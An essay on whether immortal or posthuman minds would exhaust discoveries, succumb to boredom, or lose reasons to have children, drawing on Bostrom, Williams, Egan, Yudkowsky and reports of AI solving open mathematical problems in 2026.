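Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers life after technology has solved every practical problem. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the book assumes that all worthwhile science is finished, or that the rest would require something like a particle accelerator as large as the galaxy. People could still contemplate what others had discovered and enjoy art, though Bostrom is unsure whether someone who lived for a billion years would exhaust all possible art. If so, he suggests, they could adjust their standards of what is interesting and learn to appreciate finer distinctions.

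Bostrom allows that interest may decline over a life even when learning does not. He tells his imaginary students that his lectures will probably interest them less than a toy xylophone did when they were one year old. In percentage terms, people's knowledge grows fastest in infancy. Someone who learned the same amount every year would double their knowledge in the second year but add only 0.1 percent in the year after their thousandth. Interest would start to run out almost at birth if it depended on this percentage, but it need not run out if it depends on the absolute amount learned or on how sophisticated the new knowledge is.

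He also contrasts insight with drinking tea. The profound truths that humans can understand may be limited, and a reader might exhaust what they can get from Shakespeare in a few decades of study. But someone's 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on their two-hundredth birthday, may be as good as one they drank a century earlier.

The tea example is a good answer to the fear that long lives would have no value left. It gives much less reason to expect posthumans to keep exploring, because a mind content with tea has no need to explore. Bostrom's suggestion about changing one's standards raises a similar problem. A posthuman who valued deep insight might not want to come to delight in smaller and smaller distinctions, for the same reason that it would refuse a pill that made it care about titanium cubes.

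Bostrom compares this stagnation to a living kaleidoscope, which keeps producing new patterns from the same pieces and rules, and he doesn't imagine it as tedious. It would count as endless discovery only if someone who understood the rules would still learn something from each new pattern.

### Arguments for an endless supply

Bostrom's number is one more than the total in a scene from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), in which a digital man called Peer lets software change his passions. In one phase, he has carved 162,329 table legs and is still happily working. Yudkowsky had already objected to this scene in *Complex Novelty* (2008), arguing that someone would have to be very short of ideas to do a little mathematics, write a few operas and then conclude that only table legs were left.

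Yudkowsky counts an activity as novel only if it offers something new to learn, which carving another table leg usually doesn't. What counts as novel therefore depends on the mind. A child can enjoy noughts and crosses until they see how to force a draw, and a superintelligence might find chess equally shallow. But greater intelligence also reveals problems that a simpler mind couldn't notice. Yudkowsky suspects that it opens up more novelty than it removes, since humans seem to have far more left to discover than chimpanzees do.

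He uses Busy Beaver numbers to argue that the supply of such problems never ends. If a finite set of ideas were enough to find every value, a program could apply those ideas and compute them all, which is impossible. So anyone who kept finding more values would keep needing new ideas. By contrast, a known procedure can produce as many digits of pi as anyone wants.

Whether the ten-thousandth Busy Beaver number is more worth knowing than the ten-thousandth table leg is partly a matter of taste, but the early values, at least, are connected to other questions. Finding the sixth involves a Collatz-like problem, and finding the twenty-fifth would involve settling Goldbach's conjecture. Much further along, most of the machines may be complicated only by accident and have no bearing on anything else. Yudkowsky's argument shows that new ideas will always be needed, which is more than trivial novelty,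 but it doesn't show that those ideas will always be deep.

In *Time Without End* (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson noted that Gödel had shown mathematics to be inexhaustible and hoped that physics and astronomy were too, with "new worlds to explore" however far one went into the future. He also worked out how life might last long enough to explore them. As the universe cooled, living things could think more slowly and hibernate for longer and longer periods, so that a finite store of energy would support an infinite number of thoughts.

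Dyson assumed that the universe would keep cooling towards absolute zero. After astronomers discovered that its expansion is accelerating, Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman argued in 2000 that his plan would fail, because an accelerating universe never cools below a temperature slightly above absolute zero. If they are right, any civilisation can have only a finite number of thoughts. It would presumably run out of energy with infinitely many truths still unknown, though it might run out of interesting ones much earlier.

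In *Artificial Fun*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016) try to describe which minds could enjoy which discoveries. They define a function, fun(*x*, *y*), which is true if a mind *x* can turn a string of information *y* into knowledge and either has never done so before or enjoys the process. A biologist who finds a new beetle by her usual methods has what they call novelty fun. Euler had process fun when he found a new proof that there are infinitely many primes, about two thousand years after Euclid's.

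Ziesche and Yampolskiy consider potential knowledge infinite, but they admit that they cannot prove the same about fun, because only a finite number of things might count as fun. Yet their definition suggests that fun is infinite too, because it counts anything a mind can learn for the first time as fun. That would include the next digit of pi, although they also say that many new things are boring. Without this rule, fun could be finite even if knowledge is infinite.

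Process fun still makes depletion less likely, since Euler's proof shows that an old truth can be the subject of a new discovery. But process fun depends on the mind finding the process challenging. Ziesche and Yampolskiy observe that people worry about losing this sense of challenge when they imagine enhanced humans who find all of today's challenges too easy.

### What happened to open problems in 2026

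In 2026 AI systems began solving open mathematical problems so quickly that mathematicians worried about running out. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. People and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four. In November, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of unreleased models, so the 744-state machine will never stop.

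At this rate the other 68 problems would last about a year, although they may well be harder. The count shows that a stock of problems people have considered important for decades can shrink very fast. It is much weaker evidence about whether important problems are running out in general, because a fixed list can only get shorter. A problem posed in October 2026 would need years of mentions to reach the top 100, however deep it was.

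A larger set of problems gives a different impression. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 372 results in October after giving a model about 4,000 open problems. The company classed 63 percent of the results as full solutions, or about 6 percent of the problems attempted. Each result took roughly as much computing as three hours of an ordinary subscription, so more computing might have solved many more problems. Only 21 percent of the results were counterexamples, which can refute a conjecture without explaining much. Most of the others proved or disproved something general.

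General proofs matter because their methods can lead to new questions. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could use them to do "all sorts of new things". In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes being stunned that the model had used one of his own techniques on two problems "so different, they could not be farther apart". Although each solution removes one problem, a method that works in such distant areas may make many others worth trying.

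The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) is less confident about the supply of good problems. He compares the situation to a shortage of drinking water in a country surrounded by ocean. Anyone can invent an open problem, such as finding an extremely distant digit of pi, but very few such problems lead to further insights or connect with other questions. He thinks mathematicians are now using up the fruitful ones in a "non-renewable fashion".

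Tao is partly concerned about speed. He says that even a rumour that someone is working on a promising problem can set off a rush to solve it with AI before the original project has had time to develop. The problem may then be solved without producing the new theory that ten years of work might have led to. Such rushes could make important discoveries rarer even if mathematics itself were not running out of them. A patient superintelligence with no rivals might avoid this.

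In his October lecture slides, *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) also says that most problems at the current frontier remain unsolved despite massive computing, and that the frontier will always expand because problems can be arbitrarily difficult. The two views are compatible, because mathematics can have an endless frontier while people find worthwhile problems more slowly than machines solve them. But difficulty alone does not make a problem important, so Tao's argument does not rule out a future in which every remaining problem is hard but unimportant, like calculating a distant digit of pi.

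Sciences that depend on experiments seem instead to lack the capacity to test all their hypotheses. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown with AI, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in an interview for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that tasks that "AI may not yet be very good at" still hold back discovery.

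The backlog shows that these scientists were not short of ideas to test, but not that the supply of ideas is endless or that the ideas are important. A backlog will grow whenever scientists come up with ideas faster than they can test them, even if few ideas are left to find. Codreanu and colleagues also report a shift towards safer questions, so some of the backlog may consist of minor variations on what scientists already know.

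A field can also look exhausted because people have stopped searching widely. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) analysed 39 million papers and found that after the release of ChatGPT, the range of ideas contracted and claims that something has no effect became much rarer. The timing does not prove that AI was the cause, but a contraction within a few years is much more likely to come from changes in how people do research than from a lack of things left to discover.

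A superintelligence might still need experiments to answer some scientific questions, whereas it could do mathematics by thought alone. The University of Michigan's *Scientific Challenge Atlas* collects open scientific problems that thought and computing alone might solve, and describes these as a meaningful share of the important ones. A superintelligence could work through them without going anywhere. The other problems would require it to build instruments, wait for results or send probes, so it might have more reason to explore once it had solved those that needed only thought and computing.

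### Lessing's choice

Some people would not want omniscience even if they could have it. In a theological dispute in 1778, the German writer Gotthold Ephraim Lessing imagined God holding all truth in his right hand and, in his left, only the constant drive to seek it, on the condition that the seeker would always err. Lessing said he would humbly choose the left hand, because pure truth is for God alone. He thought that searching for truth develops a person's powers and that possessing it makes people calm, lazy and proud.

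Lessing agrees with Diotima that a being who has all the truth does not seek it, but he thinks a human in that position would lose something valuable. A posthuman who shared his preference would have a reason to stop short of complete knowledge. But the choice he describes is extreme, because someone who never gets anything right is hardly discovering things. Most people who love research seem to want both the search and the answer.

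Many mathematicians say they find the activity rewarding in itself. According to an essay in Boston Review, Stefaan Vaes told the Queen of Belgium that mathematicians do research because they like it, and Pierre Deligne was delighted to learn that "one could earn one's living by playing". An omniscient being could not play in this way, but people are now finding out what happens to this kind of play when a machine will supply many of the answers on request.

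In *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem*, Ranade (2026) describes a student who used to be highly motivated. Now that models can do everything from a prompt, the student said, "I don't feel like putting in any effort at all." Ranade recalls that her own generation could not look up answers as easily and had to struggle with problems together for years, which somehow made them love the subject. Her evidence is a few conversations with students, who may also be worried about their careers. If she is right, easy answers are more dangerous to people who have not yet learned to love discovery than to those who already do.

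Getting answers on request takes away the chance to be the first to know, but it leaves other rewards of research. Djbinder notes that professional Go players could keep competing with each other after machines surpassed them, whereas a theorem stays proven once anyone has proved it. But people can still enjoy working something out for themselves, as they do with crosswords whose solutions are already in print, and they may understand the subject better as a result. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", which a correct proof does not provide if nobody has absorbed it.

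Understanding discoveries may become harder than making them. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, the computer scientist Sahai (2026) says that the AI systems he has used already produce beautiful new ideas, and he expects that all mathematicians will soon know the feeling of being unable to keep up. A person who can't keep up has more to learn than ever, even if other minds have already discovered all of it.

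Posthumans could also choose not to know some answers. Bostrom notes that people still climb Everest even though a helicopter could take them up. He briefly mentions zones where the conveniences of utopia would not work. Astral Codex Ten's reviewer wonders whether someone who regretted learning an answer could go to such a zone, have the memory erased and give up enough intelligence not to work it out again. This would let them return to searching, but only if they valued the search enough to sacrifice knowledge for it.

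A superintelligence working at the edge of what anyone knew would not have this problem, because nobody could give it the answers, but other minds might still have the problem. If minds can copy knowledge from one another, each discovery needs only one discoverer, and every other mind has to decide whether to accept the answer or look for it independently. A civilisation could then keep making discoveries for billions of years while most of its members never made one.

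## Boredom in an endless life

A posthuman could also lose interest in discovery while plenty remained to discover. In his essay *The Makropulos Case* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that anyone who lived long enough would lose interest in everything.

The heroine is Elina Makropulos, whose father, physician to a sixteenth-century emperor, tested an elixir of life on her. Williams says she is 342 and has been 42 for three hundred years. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, give her ages as 337 and 37, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. She is a celebrated singer, but she no longer enjoys anything, and singing and silence now seem the same to her. She refuses a second dose of the elixir and dies.

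### Williams's dilemma

Williams thought that Elina had run out of what he called categorical desires, which give a person a reason to go on living. In *Is Immortality Desirable?*, Pereira (2020) gives the example of wanting to earn a degree. Conditional desires, by contrast, are those a person has only on the assumption that they will be alive. Someone who expects to be hungry tomorrow wants there to be food, but the food is not a reason to live until tomorrow.

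Williams argued that categorical desires exist by considering a person who thinks about suicide and decides against it. The desire that settles the question cannot depend on the person's being alive, because the person is deciding whether to stay alive. Williams also wrote, as Gorman notes in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited* (2016), that most people have a network of projects, so they can lose one and carry on. But he thought a bare wish to stay alive was not enough, because someone who seriously asks whether to continue needs a desire for something else to support that wish.

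Williams set two conditions for an endless life to be worth wanting. The person who lives it must be the same person who now wants it, and the life must offer some hope of satisfying the desires that person has now. These conditions create a dilemma for Elina. If she keeps her present categorical desires, she will eventually satisfy them or stop caring about them. If new desires keep replacing them, the woman alive in ten thousand years may have so little in common with Elina that she is no longer the same person.

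If he was right, long familiarity could end the wish to explore even in a posthuman who knew little. But his argument is about human character, so it applies most directly to uploads and other posthumans who keep that character.

### Can every desire run out?

Fischer distinguishes self-exhausting pleasures, such as climbing a mountain just to prove that one can, from repeatable ones, such as music, good food and sex, which he has long argued never wear out. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote Corliss Lamont, who still loved drinking water after sixty-two years. Someone who spaced out the repeatable pleasures sensibly might have a reason to live for ever.

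Music is a better example than water. Thirst is a conditional desire, and hardly anyone lives in order to drink, but a person might well want to live until next week's concert. Gorman replies that boredom is a response to a lack of interest, not a lack of pleasure, so a pleasant activity can still become boring. Even if Fischer is right, his repeatable pleasures would protect a posthuman's will to live better than its will to explore, because a mind could be happy with music forever without discovering anything.

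Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin also consider projects directed at the world, such as curing diseases and writing novels. New diseases appear and people write new novels, but the two philosophers think pessimists imagine these projects as a large, fixed stock of library books, which an immortal reader would finish. They concede that the library comparison may fit fundamental truths better, because physicists might one day complete their theory. Applying the theory to particular problems would still be interesting work.

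However, a larger supply of problems does not answer the worry that an immortal might stop caring about them. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote Shelly Kagan, who imagines an immortal mathematician with an endless supply of problems coming across "a math problem I haven't solved before" and thinking, so what?

Jeremy Wisnewski accepts that categorical desires can run out, but thinks they can revive. He imagines an immortal who wants to be the best musician ever by mastering every instrument. After almost a million years the musician succeeds, and is then bored for several centuries until someone invents a new instrument. If inventions keep coming, his life will always become worth living again.

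Burley (2008), in *Immortality and boredom*, objects that this success would not be very satisfying. He imagines Gulliver racing the tiny Lilliputians, who have trained for years and sprint as fast as they can while he wins at a brisk walk. Gulliver has little right to feel proud, and neither does a musician who has practised for a million years and beats rivals who have practised for a few decades. Wisnewski also offers the example of someone who wants to experience every possible bodily pleasure and escapes boredom through new technology. Burley thinks this assumes what Wisnewski needs to prove, since Williams would expect an immortal to tire of such sensations.

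Burley's objection to the musician works only because the musician is competing with mortals. If everyone were unageing, the others would have had time to practise too, and a musician who simply loved learning instruments would not need to beat anyone. Gorman's objection, that the new instruments would have to be different in interesting ways, would still apply. Someone who had mastered the ordinary trumpet might not find one with a slightly longer bell worth learning. The same could be true of an explorer who had visited a million planets and was approaching another very similar one.

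Gorman thinks some desires avoid both problems. A painter can want to paint her best picture yet, succeed, and then want the same thing again, and each attempt gives her something new to think about. Someone who wants to do one good deed a day will keep finding different things to do, because other people's needs change. Gorman adds that repeatedly making scientific discoveries would arguably not be boring. A wish to understand something new each year can be satisfied and renewed like the painter's, as long as there are discoveries that differ in interesting ways.

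### Change without becoming someone else

Most people already replace their desires gradually. An adult shares very few projects with the toddler they were, yet few people think the toddler died. Danaher, writing for IEET, suggests that a self can last if each stage of a life shares some memories, beliefs and desires with the next, even if the first and last stages have nothing in common. This is a good answer to the claim that the original person would no longer exist. It is less helpful to someone deciding now whether to want a life whose later stages will contain nothing they care about.

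Gorman reads Williams differently. On this reading, a person's character allows new desires but limits which ones they can come to have. Anyone is free to start learning Japanese or playing tennis, but whether they can take an interest in it depends on who they are and what they have already done. Someone who takes up tennis only because they need a reason to live will feel alienated from it. A person could therefore run out of pursuits that can interest them, even if there are infinitely many possible pursuits.

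It does not follow that the personal supply is finite just because only a few pursuits are open to someone at any given moment. Finishing one can open up others, as learning a language can lead to an interest in its poetry. Suppose that each interest, by the time it is exhausted, has led to two new ones with probability *p* and to none with probability 1 − *p*. Let *q* be the chance that the line of interests descending from a single interest eventually dies out. It dies out if the interest leads to nothing, or if it leads to two new ones and both of their lines die out, so

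*q* = (1 − *p*) + *pq*².

If *p* is one half or less, the only solution is *q* = 1, so boredom is certain eventually. If *p* is three quarters, *q* is one third, and someone who began with ten independent interests would have only a (1/3)¹⁰ chance of ever running out, or about one in 59,000. A fairly small difference in how readily interests lead to others can therefore determine whether an endless life becomes boring.

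The calculation assumes that *p* stays the same as the person learns, but Yudkowsky observes in *Complex Novelty* that learning "uses up fun", so the second Rubik's Cube is less exciting than the first. Learning also opens up new problems, as greater intelligence does. He points out that inventing group theory is easier for someone who has already solved the cube. Posthumans who could enlarge their minds might therefore keep *p* high, while a mind with fixed abilities would have fewer ways to do so.

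Gorman concludes that whether an endless life becomes boring depends on the individual, and that nobody alive knows which kind of individual they are. Finding out whether a project can stay interesting for ever would require living far longer than anyone has. Some philosophers are confident that they would not get bored. Derek Parfit is reported to have said that he never tired of hearing *The Marriage of Figaro*, but he had heard it for only a few decades. In a later chapter, *Taking Stock of the Risks of Life Without Death*, Gorman again argues that nobody is in a good position to be confident about living for ever.

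This uncertainty weakens Williams's claim that boredom is inevitable and his critics' optimism equally. Posthumans might also differ from one another, and if only some were prone to exhaustion, the population would not stop exploring all at once.

### How long a life, and what kind of boredom

If each person has a limited supply of categorical desires, those desires will run out after a finite time. Samuel Scheffler concludes that Williams's argument applies to any sufficiently long life and so is not really about immortality. It could therefore apply to posthumans who do not age but are certain to die eventually. Danaher notes that the argument gives no reason to oppose modest extensions of the present human lifespan.

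The argument does not establish how long a life must be before boredom sets in. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin think three hundred years is implausibly short. They cite the longevity researcher Steven Austad's estimate that people immune to ageing and disease would live an average of 5,775 years before a fatal accident. If the accident risk stayed constant, about 42 percent of them would still be alive after 5,000 years. People whose interests lasted longer than 5,000 years would therefore have a good chance of dying before they became bored. An upload with backup copies might be much harder to kill, and so more likely to live long enough to become bored.

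Scheffler also thinks Williams noticed a conflict between being absorbed in life and having a stable self. People live best when an activity makes them forget themselves. But a character stable enough to be worth preserving limits the projects a person can care about, and once those run out, the person has only a dull self to occupy them. Scheffler writes that our reasons to live are, in a sense, "reasons not to live as oneself". Danaher suspects that this argument requires a person's character to stay too constant. A researcher could lose herself in one problem after another, and her character could change a little with each.

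In *Fear, Death, and Confidence*, Scheffler makes the broader argument that human values depend on death. This argument would apply to someone with unfinished projects as well as to someone who had run out of them.

Bortolotti and Nagasawa (2009), in *Immortality without boredom*, distinguish situational boredom, a response to particular circumstances, from habitual boredom, a lasting condition. They conclude that Williams offers no persuasive argument that an immortal life must be boring. People often get bored with an activity they repeat, but it does not follow that they will become bored with everything. They may just need to do something else for a while.

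Gorman makes a similar distinction in more detail. A person can be bored with one thing or with everything, and the boredom can be fleeting or insurmountable. Someone tired of a television show after four episodes may enjoy it again next week, while a coin collector may lose interest in coins for good. Williams's argument depends on the most extreme combination, in which a person is bored with everything and is right to think that nothing will ever interest them again. Ordinary experience of boredom is weak evidence that such boredom occurs, because a tired or distracted person can fail to notice what is still interesting.

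Immortals might instead still care about their projects but never get round to them. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin call this motivation-boredom, and they find the idea in Todd May and Martha Nussbaum, who argue that limited time gives human activities much of their intensity. May writes that for an immortal "there would always be time". An explorer, for example, could postpone a voyage indefinitely.

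Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin reply that this is a problem only for beings who cannot die, since anyone who could have a fatal accident tomorrow still has a reason to hurry. They may be conceding too much about strict immortality, because some opportunities expire even for those who cannot die. An immortal astronomer would still have to observe a supernova while it was visible. Motivation-boredom is a greater danger to a strictly immortal mathematician, whose unsolved problems will still be there in a billion years.

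### Losing what one values

Mitchell-Yellin, in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality* (2021), thinks the debate has relied too much on desires. Someone who gets a watch they wanted can sensibly stop wanting it, but if they value it, they will go on caring about it, feel bad when it gets scratched and want to protect it. People usually start or continue valuing something once they have it, so satisfaction does not end valuing as it can end a desire.

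Wanting and valuing also respond differently to loss. People can want things that do not exist, and sometimes they invent them. But Mitchell-Yellin argues that it makes no sense to keep valuing a watch after a recycling plant has melted it down, although one can value the memory of it. An immortal would outlive many friends, landscapes and works of art, so Mitchell-Yellin thinks the greater threat to a meaningful endless life is losing what one values rather than having too much of it.

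The desire to answer a particular question ends when someone finds the answer, and Mitchell-Yellin accepts that someone who values a pursuit can no longer value it once it is over. But a biologist who loves coral reefs has more to care about as she learns more. She would lose her reason to study them if the reefs died, however much she still didn't know. Posthumans with this kind of attachment would have a strong motive to protect what they studied, and might use some of their resources to preserve a few loved places instead of searching for new ones.

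An interest in mathematics would be safer than an interest in reefs, because nothing can destroy the prime numbers. A mathematician could still lose the community of people who share the work.

### Editing boredom away

In the arguments so far, an immortal cannot change its own psychology. Peer, the digital man in Egan's *Permutation City*, can change his. Software called his exoself gives him a new vocation at random intervals. Before he took up making table legs, he read all the higher mathematics in the central library and proved new results in group theory. Before that he wrote more than three hundred comic operas, and before that he studied the human brain for sixty-seven years. Each pursuit absorbed him completely while it lasted.

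This works very well as a cure for Elina's boredom. Peer always has a categorical desire, and he currently wants to finish his two hundred thousandth table leg. His exoself happened to choose woodwork next and could choose mathematics again, so, as one reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out, he isn't carving because he has exhausted everything better. People's present interests come largely from genes, upbringing and luck, which they didn't choose either, whereas Peer agreed to let software choose his interests.

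The case for calling Peer's random changes of interest a loss of self starts from a remark by Williams that Gorman quotes. People may not care about a future too far removed from their present interests, but they might care about it again if they could see "a series of changes leading from here to there". Someone who studied the brain, then became interested in music and later in opera, would have gone through such a series. Peer switches between group theory and making table legs at random, so while he loves group theory, he has no more reason to look forward to the woodwork than to a stranger's hobby. By the goal-preservation argument, a mind that wanted its mathematics to continue would refuse to have its interests changed this way.

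Gorman's worry about alienation applies less to Peer than one might expect. People who talk themselves into a hobby to avoid boredom are interested in it only as a means to that end, as a passenger looks for a seat on a plane only to get to London. But once the exoself has edited Peer, table legs interest him for their own sake.

Mitchell-Yellin describes experiments in which Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols asked people to imagine meeting someone they had last seen forty years earlier, at the age of 25. People were more likely to call the acquaintance a different person if moral traits, such as sensitivity to others' suffering, had changed than if memory or preferences had. By this standard, Peer's change from operas to woodwork would matter little. But he has also lost interest in the Elysians, the other inhabitants of his world, and a loss of concern for other people might matter much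 more. The experiments recorded opinions about how deeply someone had changed, so they do not settle whether that person would survive in Williams's sense.

A posthuman could get most of the benefit of Peer's method, and lose less, if it kept its friends and its love of discovery and let the exoself choose only which subject to study next. It would then have a reason to look forward to each change, because it would know there was something to find out. Whether such editing helps or harms the posthuman therefore depends largely on which traits and attachments it preserves.

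The effect on exploration would also depend on the edit. A mind that deleted its capacity for boredom might keep working on the same table leg forever. Random changes of vocation would keep some exploration going in a large population. If a million minds used exoselves like Peer's, and each spent a thousandth of its time on astronomy, there would be about a thousand astronomers at any moment, though hardly any would stay astronomers for long.

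### Memory, repetition and forgetting

Even a mind that never edited itself would have to repeat an earlier state within 2ⁿ steps if it had a fixed memory of *n* bits. If it received no outside input and each state determined the next, it would then repeat the same sequence of states for ever.

A mind that loops back to an earlier state could not be bored by the repetition. Boredom with repetition requires remembering the earlier occasions, and the mind's memories would also return to what they were, leaving no record of the previous loop.

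Avoiding exact repetition also takes very little memory. A 333-bit counter, which needs about as much storage as 42 letters of ordinary text, has 2³³³ (about 1.7 × 10¹⁰⁰) possible states, so it could take 10¹⁰⁰ steps without repeating one. At a trillion steps a second, that would take roughly 3 × 10⁸⁰ years. Each doubling of the required lifetime adds one bit to the memory the mind needs.

A counter does not make life interesting, even though Peer could make each moment technically different from every other by numbering his table legs. People want novelty to give them new things to think about, and repeating the same thoughts with different numbers attached does not do that.

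Remembering everything takes far more memory, because a complete record grows in proportion to the length of the life, and no finite memory could hold a complete record of an endless one. A mind that saved one bit at each of 10¹⁰⁰ steps would need 10¹⁰⁰ bits, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Someone who saved a gigabyte a day for a billion years would fill about 365 million one-terabyte drives, which a rich civilisation could probably provide for a few of its members.

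An endless life would therefore have to include forgetting, which can make old pursuits feel new again. Suppose that each pursuit stays interesting for fifty years and takes a thousand years to forget. A person with 21 such pursuits would have forgotten the first by the time they finished the other twenty, and could start again. They would not need an infinite supply of interests or an exoself. Gorman uses a similar example of someone who takes up the piano again after a thousand-year break.

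Gorman sees two difficulties with relying on forgetting to prevent boredom. The first is that memory is selective, and people may be least likely to forget the most interesting parts of a pursuit. Posthumans might avoid this by choosing which memories to delete. The second is harder to avoid, because an intelligent immortal could work out that it had probably learned the piano many times before, even if it remembered none of those times, and might find it futile to begin again. It could delete that thought too, but it would have to remain ignorant of a quite simple fact about its own life. Gorman thinks people would differ in how much the futility bothered them.

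Forgetting has another drawback for a posthuman who wants discoveries, because it restores the experience of finding something out but gives the civilisation nothing new if a record of the answer survives elsewhere. Returning to the same few planets could also satisfy a forgetful explorer, so forgetting might preserve curiosity for as long as the mind existed while removing any need to travel farther.

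### Bored explorers and contented ones

Boredom often prompts exploration, as it did in the learning agents that Yu and colleagues built. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin mention Wowbagger, an immortal in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* series, who is so bored that he decides to insult everyone in the universe individually, in alphabetical order. He visits many worlds to do this, though he is not curious about any of them.

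Fleeting boredom drives a person towards something else only if they expect it to be better. Someone with insurmountable boredom, like Elina's, is bored even by the prospect of anything new, so they have no such hope and no reason to explore.

Contentment can also stop exploration. Burley quotes Christine Overall's remark that a dog that woke each day to the prospect of "breakfast and a walk" could probably be happy for eternity. Such a dog would live without boredom but discover little. A posthuman that cured its boredom by becoming more like the dog would avoid Elina's fate but lose one motive that might have led it to explore.

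A mind that wanted to keep exploring might therefore choose to stay capable of boredom. It could set its threshold so that familiar things became dull fairly quickly while unfamiliar ones still seemed promising. If it fell into Elina's condition, it might have no desire left to repair itself, so it would do better to arrange the repair in advance.

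## Would immortality remove the reasons to reproduce?

If Diotima and Hand are right to tie reproduction to death, a posthuman that kept its curiosity could still see no point in having children. But people have children for many reasons, and posthumans might make new minds in ways that people cannot, so immortality could affect some kinds of reproduction far more than others.

### Children, designed minds, copies and growth

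Human parents don't choose their child's character, and they spend about twenty years raising the child. A posthuman might design a mind with the character and skills it wanted, or copy itself and immediately have a second adult with all its memories. It could also enlarge itself by adding memory and processors. This would not be reproduction, since it creates no new mind, but it would use matter and energy that could otherwise go to making one. A posthuman that mainly wanted more thinking done might prefer enlarging itself to reproducing.

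Immortality could make copying pointless if the copies were only backups, because a mind that could not die would not need one. A mind that did not age but could still die in an accident would have a strong reason to keep a backup, since it could lose thousands of years of life, but that backup might stay in storage and never be run. Copies could also be made to do work. An astronomer who wanted to watch ten stars at once could send ten copies of herself, and she would have just as much reason to do so if she could never die.

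Immortal beings would also keep most reasons for designing a mind. They might want a colleague with unusual talents, or company on a long voyage. Immortality would remove the reason only for a designer who wanted a successor.

### Which reasons for having children depend on death

Parents who have lost a child sometimes have another, and governments sometimes encourage births after a war. Both are responses to someone's death, but not the parents' own. The wish for an heir does depend on the parents' own death, but an unageing person might still want to leave something of herself behind. Diotima observed that people change piece by piece even within one life, and someone who expected to be almost a stranger to herself in ten thousand years might want a child, or a copy, to carry on with what she cares about now.

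People also have children for help. Wisman and Goldenberg (2005) mention in *From the Grave to the Cradle* that traditional societies have relied on children as a kind of retirement pension. This reason depends more on frailty than on death. Unageing parents would not become frail, and if they needed workers, they could design or copy some without waiting twenty years for children to grow up.

Love and companionship are reasons to have children that have little to do with death. Parents enjoy their children's company, and in an unageing family they could do so for millennia, although after a few centuries a mother and daughter might seem more like old friends. Other people want a child because they think life is good and would like someone else to have it. Philosophers disagree about whether creating a person can benefit that person, but the answer does not depend on how long the parents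 live.

Children also bring new ways of seeing things. In *The Human Condition* (1958), Hannah Arendt used the word "natality" for the human capacity to begin something new, which she traced to our being born into the world as newcomers. Hans Jonas drew on her idea in his 1992 essay *The Burden and Blessing of Mortality*. He thought habit dulls even active minds, so the world needs people seeing it for the first time, and the old have to die to make room for them. In an earlier book, he concluded that a society that abolished death would have to abolish births too.

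Jonas thinks immortals could not go on having children and would be worse off without them. He does not suggest that they would stop wanting children. By his reasoning, immortality would make newcomers more valuable, because a society whose members never died would have no other source of fresh views.

Posthumans might get some of this freshness in other ways, but a child fits Arendt's idea better than the alternatives. Someone who had deleted every memory of the piano could take it up again as a beginner, but they would keep the same temperament, and presumably their property and influence. A copy would start out as set in its ways as the original. A designed mind could be new, but it would be less likely to surprise anyone if its designer had settled what it would be like.

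Cruz (2015), in *The Evolution of Human Birth and Transhumanist Proposals of Enhancement*, defends human birth against transhumanists such as Max More, who wrote an open letter telling Mother Nature that humans would now correct her mistakes. Cruz thinks that if More's corrections succeeded, improving humanity would no longer require new generations, and having children would become "a matter of sheer whim". He objects that humans owe much of what they value in themselves to the trouble of bearing and raising children. Because human babies were so helpless, mothers needed other people's support, which favoured cooperation and empathy, and a long childhood gave the young more time to learn.

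Cruz may be right about how empathy and intelligence evolved, but posthumans could keep both traits after the process that produced them stopped, just as people have kept their taste for sugar. He grants that childless people are no less intelligent than parents, and says his argument concerns the species. His argument would be stronger if each generation had to learn empathy again by looking after children. Even if having children became a whim, posthumans might still have them, since people go to a lot of trouble for things they merely want.

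### Do thoughts of death make people want children?

If people want children partly because they will die, thinking about death might make them want more. Terror management theory, an approach in social psychology, predicts this. It proposes that people cope with the fear of death by attaching themselves to things that will outlast them, such as a nation or a religion, and children could serve the same purpose.

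Wisman and Goldenberg tested the prediction on students in Amsterdam. In their first experiment, 76 students wrote either about their own death or about watching television. They then filled in a questionnaire about their mood, to take their minds off the subject, and said how many children they would like in fantasy and in reality. Men who had written about television wanted 2.00 children on average, and men who had written about death wanted 2.78. The corresponding averages for women were 2.53 and 2.30, which was not a reliable difference.

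Two further experiments replaced television with a visit to the dentist as the comparison topic, to test whether any unpleasant thought had the same effect as thinking about death. The number of children men wanted rose from 2.13 to 2.87 in one experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and from 1.91 to 2.85 in the other. Thinking about death again did not increase the number of children women wanted, and the most career-minded women wanted fewer.

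The researchers suspected that these women saw children as a threat to their careers. In a fourth experiment, 80 women read an invented newspaper article about motherhood and careers. Among those whose version said the two went well together, women who had been thinking about death wanted more children than women who had been thinking about television. However, the television group gave unexpectedly low numbers after reading this version, which may account for some of the difference.

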